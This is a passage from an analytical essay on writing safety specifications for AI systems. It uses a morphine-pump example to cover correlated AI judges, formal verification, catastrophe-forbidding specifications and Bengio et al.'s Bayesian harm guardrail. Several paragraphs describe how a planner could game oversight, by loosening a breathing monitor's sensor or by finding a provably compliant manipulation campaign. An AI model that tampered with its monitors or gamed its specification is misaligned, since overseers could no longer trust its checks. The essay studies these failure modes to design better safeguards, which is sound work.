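independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of the mistakes that all nine shared came from seeing a contradiction that wasn't there. In a check on specifications, that particular mistake would block good drafts instead of passing bad ones.

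Judges from different developers are better than several copies of one judge, but the gain is limited. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models labelled products for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With a correlation of ρ, a growing panel approaches the equivalent of 1/ρ independent judges, so even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.9 independent ones at the higher correlation and 2.9 at the lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that shared errors remain after changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed.

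The drafting model is a particularly poor choice of checker. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had models judge wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, it found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'.

None of these studies measures how often two models misread a safety requirement in the same way, so the share *s* in the formula remains unknown. Researchers could fairly easily estimate it by collecting drafts that people with authority over the requirement have rejected, showing each one to other models, and counting how many they approve. They would need to report language, fact and value gaps separately, because the rates could differ greatly. Models from different developers apply the same written principles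 differently, so a second developer's model might reveal some value judgments that the first model made without stating them.

For a value gap, disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because it shows the hospital a decision it has to make. If two models both write 40 mg for dying patients, they may have predicted what the hospital wants or been trained on the same articles about surgical patients.

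## Specifications that ask less of the drafting model

A second model may share the drafting model's view of how much risk a dying patient can accept, in which case its approval means little. The hospital could instead write specifications that contain fewer such judgments. It could specify only how the pump's software behaves, forbid only the worst outcomes, refuse every doubtful dose, or weigh several interpretations of "dangerous" against each other.

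### Proving that software doesn't crash

Hardly anyone wants a program to crash when it opens a damaged file, so a specification that forbids crashes leaves very little dispute about values. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of this kind, produced with the formal-methods company Theorem. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

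The specifications came from fuzz tests that developers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library large numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for failures, but it covers only the inputs it tries. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test's expected result into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests and show that for any input under 64 megabytes the program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing outside its allotted memory) and no failed assertion.

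The tests were converted into specifications automatically, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, so Claude had almost nothing to interpret. It wrote about 180 million lines of proofs and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The proofs cover only a program that runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They leave out faults that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when hardware misbehaves. They also don't cover the compiled code that most phones and desktop computers run, because those devices use other processors. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still contain other kinds of bug.

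A specification that only forbids crashes can miss other serious bugs. A compression library that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it would satisfy the specification unless a developer had put an assertion against this in the test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A photo program that shows private albums to strangers may never crash. Likewise, pump software that provably never crashes could still deliver 240 mg of morphine a day. To forbid such behavior, somebody has to write the implicit rule down, which brings back the drafting problem.

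Sometimes people have already written the specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the format. In another part of the project, it produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how standard Python behaves. That account could itself be wrong, so it was still useful to compare the new interpreter with the standard one. The two gave the same result on 99.95 per cent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 on which they differed were all known edge cases. A hospital couldn't check its pump rules this way, because it has no equivalent of standard Python to compare them with.

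Signal, the encrypted messaging service, is a harder case because an AI agent wrote the specifications, with guidance from people. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves several security properties of Signal's reference code. One is forward secrecy, which roughly means that a thief who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The system accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specifications. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

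That cuts what needs careful reading by a factor of 250, but 26,000 lines would still fill about 500 printed pages. Programmers who reviewed single AI-written assertions missed half of the incorrect ones. The agent could at least draw on definitions of forward secrecy that cryptographers have debated for decades, whereas a drafting model that has to define "dangerous" for a dying patient has much less to draw on.

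The result of such work is harder to interpret when humans give less guidance. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts yielded 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but like Ammann, they think the remaining risk lies in the specification and its assumptions, so they don't think an experiment like this shows that the code is correct. They write for a company that sells formal verification and so benefits if customers believe specifications need experts.

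Specifying only narrow properties removes most value judgments from the draft, but someone still has to decide which properties are worth proving. A hospital that asked only for proof that its dosing software won't crash would have decided, perhaps without noticing, to rely on other safeguards to prevent wrong doses.

### Forbidding catastrophes

No short list of technical properties covers what might go wrong with an AI system that can act almost anywhere. Dalrymple proposes specifying what must never happen, without settling what would be good. He considers preventing extinction easier than working out what humanity wants, and thinks that success would give people more time for the harder problem. In his plan, people argue about values only while they draft the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than they are. The far more capable planner's arguments are limited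 to the factual question of whether its plan meets the specification within the world model.

This suits a drafting model whose values may be slightly off. Models from different developers disagreed about whether a science curriculum without evolution was acceptable, but they would probably all agree that a plan must not kill a billion people. The trouble is that a verifier needs a boundary, and the boundary lies among less extreme cases. Suppose the specification requires that

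*P*(the plan causes more than *N* deaths within *T* years) < *p*.

With *N* set to a million, the rule allows a plan that kills 900,000 people, and with *N* set to ten it probably forbids building a motorway. If *T* is short, the rule doesn't cover pollution that shortens lives fifty years later. "Causes" requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so a default has to be chosen again. A drafting model could fill in all of this without anyone objecting, since each number looks like a technical detail.

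Some catastrophes also involve no deaths. In an online discussion, a critic asked Dalrymple how he would rule out an AI that manipulated people on such a scale that everyone in effect went insane. A specification that forbids this directly has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The critic thought that would require knowing which conclusions are wrong by human values or by sound reasoning, so this one catastrophe might be as hard to specify as human values.

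Dalrymple relied on indirect restrictions instead. He proposed penalizing the planner for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. The world model would also contain very little about how people make decisions, so the planner couldn't work out how to steer them, and its best way to limit divergence would be to leave them alone. He acknowledged that somebody could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language. The planner could then find a persuasive campaign and correctly prove that the campaign met the specification.

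The critic asked how anyone would measure divergence. Every useful plan has countless side effects. A new vaccine changes who is alive in ten years, whom they meet and which children are born. A measure that counted all these changes equally would rule the vaccine out, so its designer has to decide which changes are important and which are trivial. That decision is a value judgment, even though the resulting measure looks like a neutral distance between two states of the world.

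Even a perfect specification of this kind would not cover ordinary harms. A robot that ignores a fallen man hasn't caused a catastrophe, and neither has a pump that kills one patient. The hospital would still need its own rules, and those rules would have gaps.

### The price of refusing

The hospital's rules could at least be sufficient, meaning that they accept nothing the hospital would forbid. If the drafter can't tell whether the limit for dying patients should be 40 or 60 mg, it then writes 40. Searches through entailment graphs follow the same policy. The drafter no longer needs to know the exact boundary of acceptable doses, only some doses that are clearly acceptable. The drawback is that the system refuses some people's acceptable requests.

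That cost grows with the length of the specification. Suppose each clause wrongly refuses 2 per cent of acceptable plans, and that the clauses make these errors independently. A specification with *k* clauses then refuses

1 − 0.98*ᵏ*

of all acceptable plans, which is 33 per cent for 20 clauses and 87 per cent for 100. A general-purpose assistant might well need more than 100. People who depend on such a system will press for looser rules or turn to a less cautious product, and clauses that somebody relaxes in a hurry may get less scrutiny than the original draft did.

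In the extreme case, a cautious rule leaves no options. Dalrymple once suggested that a powerful AI should consider only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence. A critic replied with two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who both believe that heretics must suffer but define heretics differently, so that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life then makes the world worse by Gregg's or Jeff's standards, so no improvement passes the test. Ignoring objections like theirs would fix this, but somebody would have to decide whose objections count.

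Refusing to act can also do harm. A parcel robot that rejects a route delivers late, which is usually minor. But a pump that withholds a dose leaves a patient in pain, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while someone reviews its plan. If the hospital would accept neither leaving a dying woman in severe pain nor giving her the only dose that would relieve it, no specification for her case is sufficient, because the hospital would forbid every possible action, including doing nothing.

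A sufficient specification therefore depends on a fallback that the system can use when no plan passes, and that people would accept in every situation. The parcel robot might pull over and wait. The pump might slow to a trickle and call a nurse, if one is on duty. The choice of fallback determines who bears the consequences of the drafter's doubts, so it deserves as much attention as the limits.

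### Keeping several readings

A drafter can also leave open which specification is correct. The guaranteed-safe AI framework allows a probability distribution over several specifications. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked out what one can guarantee with such a distribution. LawZero's Scientist AI, the predictor without goals, is one kind of system that might supply the probabilities.

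The paper describes a hypothetical committee of wise people, each with a different theory that fits the evidence so far. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the member with the correct theory may be outvoted. If it instead uses the highest risk that any member predicts, the true risk can't be higher than that prediction. But one member with an absurd theory could then block every action, so the committee should give less weight to theories that the evidence supports less.

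A theory here can include an interpretation of what "harm" means. Suppose a drafting model offers three readings of "dangerous dose", and the planner proposes a treatment for one patient. The weights and risks are invented:

| A dose is dangerous if | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| it departs from the prescription | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| it exceeds the pharmacy's daily limit | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
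| it makes breathing dangerously slow | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.0311, so the average probability of harm is about 3 per cent. A hospital with a 5 per cent limit would accept the treatment based on the average, but refuse it based on the worst reading, which gives 30 per cent. The average is below the limit only because the two readings about paperwork have most of the weight. If the hospital meant slow breathing, the patient faces six times the risk it allows.

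Bengio and colleagues keep only the credible readings, so that far-fetched ones don't block everything. They rank the theories by weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. They keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain.

In the example, the reading about breathing has a weight of 0.1 and all three readings together have a weight of 1, so the reading about breathing stays on the list only if α is at most 0.1. If α is 0.05, it stays and the hospital refuses the treatment. If α is 0.15, it drops out, the highest remaining probability is 0.002, and the treatment passes easily. A badly chosen α can make the cautious rule more lenient than the plain average, which counts the reading about breathing.

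The theorem shows how small α has to be. Let *P*(*i*\*) be the weight of the true theory before any evidence arrives, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × *P*(*i*\*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list for ever, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure. The proof uses the fact that the evidence comes from the true theory, so it seldom counts heavily against that theory. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Since all the weights together add up to 1, a theory whose weight stays above α can't drop off the list.

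If the reading about breathing was correct and started with a weight of 0.1, a hospital that accepted a 5 per cent chance of failure would need an α below 0.005. If the model had started with a thousand equally likely readings, α would have to be below 0.00005. Nobody knows which reading is true, so the hospital has to guess how low its starting weight might have been.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Once there is enough evidence, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. In the table, that theory is again the reading about breathing, so the hospital would refuse the treatment. But the result doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a hospital's patients and habits change over time.

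### What the bound assumes

Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a weight above zero. For a specification, this means the drafting model must have thought of the right reading. If the hospital would also count severe, untreated pain as harm, but no reading mentions pain, the average and the worst case may both be low for a treatment that leaves the patient in agony, and more caution about the listed readings would not correct this.

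The evidence must also bear on the question. Medical records can show how morphine affects breathing, but only people's verdicts can show whether the hospital meant breathing or the prescription. The paper leaves to future work the design of a process that produces information about harm. It mentions that a language model could supply a definition of harm, "perhaps unreliably", in which case the model's own values would enter the calculation directly.

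Evidence may never separate some readings. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which harm means that harm has occurred with one in which harm means that someone has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes. For a pump, the two readings might be "breathing is slow" and "the monitor reports slow breathing". A planner that loosened the monitor's sensor would avoid harm only under the second reading. A small enough α keeps both readings on the list, which should make the guardrail more likely to block such tampering. The average offers less protection because it depends on starting weights that no evidence has corrected. Evidence also can't separate readings that differ only on dying patients until someone asks the hospital about such a patient.

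The bound also assumes exact calculations over all the theories, which are impractical for a realistic world model. A neural network could estimate the weights, but the paper lists as an open problem how to stop a planner from finding loopholes in the estimates.

The paper's own experiment shows that this caution can reduce reward. In a simple game, an agent picks one of ten options up to 25 times and learns about their rewards as it goes. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes, so the options with the highest rewards are often the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games for each setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average.

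The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005. The theorem's guarantee holds at values that low, but in this game the guardrail would then block nearly everything the agent could do.

The hospital would also have to limit risk over the patient's whole stay, because the risks of individual decisions add up. A guardrail that allowed a 10 per cent risk per action often let the game explode even when it had the true theory, since 25 such actions carry a combined risk of 93 per cent. At the hospital's limit of 5 per cent per decision, the combined risk of 25 treatment decisions could reach 72 per cent.

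Weighted readings are still useful without the theorem. When one reading gives a risk of 0.001 and another gives 0.3, the system could refuse the treatment for now and ask the hospital which reading it meant. This takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, and the model can learn from the answer.

### Whether a complete specification of harm is impossible

One critic of the whole enterprise thinks that no amount of care can succeed. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that nobody can completely specify harm in any system where its true meaning lies outside the specification. Let *O* be the truth about which situations are harmful, and let *S* be the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is for a situation picked at random. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes.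 The central theorem is that

*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*),

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof is a sketch. The truth is external to the specification, so it contains information the specification lacks. A perfect specification would contain all the information, so none can exist.

The first step assumes the conclusion. A committee might rule that two situations are harmful and two are harmless, and a clerk might copy the rulings into a list. The committee is external to the list, yet the list removes all the uncertainty, so the entropy and the mutual information both equal 1 bit. Young could define "external" to exclude such cases, but then the theorem would only restate the definition. If every situation is harmless, the theorem fails outright, because the entropy is zero and mutual information can't be less than zero.

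A better argument is that people disagree about harm and new situations keep arising, so a finite document probably won't match every future verdict. Young's examples support this claim about people and the world, but information theory doesn't prove it. The paper also proposes to estimate *H*(*O*) from how much people disagree about which situations are harmful, which is a different quantity. If everyone agreed on which 500 of 1,000 situations were harmful, the entropy would still be 1 bit.

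Even a sound version of the theorem would leave sufficient specifications untouched. By "complete" Young means a perfect match with the truth, which only a faithful specification needs. The paper measures alignment by the ratio *I*(*O*; *S*) / *H*(*O*) and describes a system with a lower ratio as more dangerous. With two harmless and two harmful plans, all equally likely, the ratio comes out as follows:

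| Specification | Harmless plans accepted | Harmful plans accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Every verdict reversed | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Too strict | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Too permissive | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio doesn't distinguish between wrongly refusing harmless plans and wrongly accepting harmful ones. A specification that accepts only harmful plans gets the highest possible ratio, because reversing its verdicts would reveal which plans are harmful. Three of the five specifications accept no harmful plans, and their ratios range from 0 to 1.

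Young comes closest to discussing sufficient specifications when remarking that the difficulty with harm isn't merely a matter of adding safety margins to known quantities. A margin works well for some requirements. A hospital worried about overdoses knows that less morphine is safer, so it can set a strict limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins. But Young also describes a triage system that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. A margin has no safe direction in that case, because either choice leaves someone untreated and refusing to choose leaves all six untreated. The hospital has to decide whom it would treat first before anyone can write a sufficient specification for that system.
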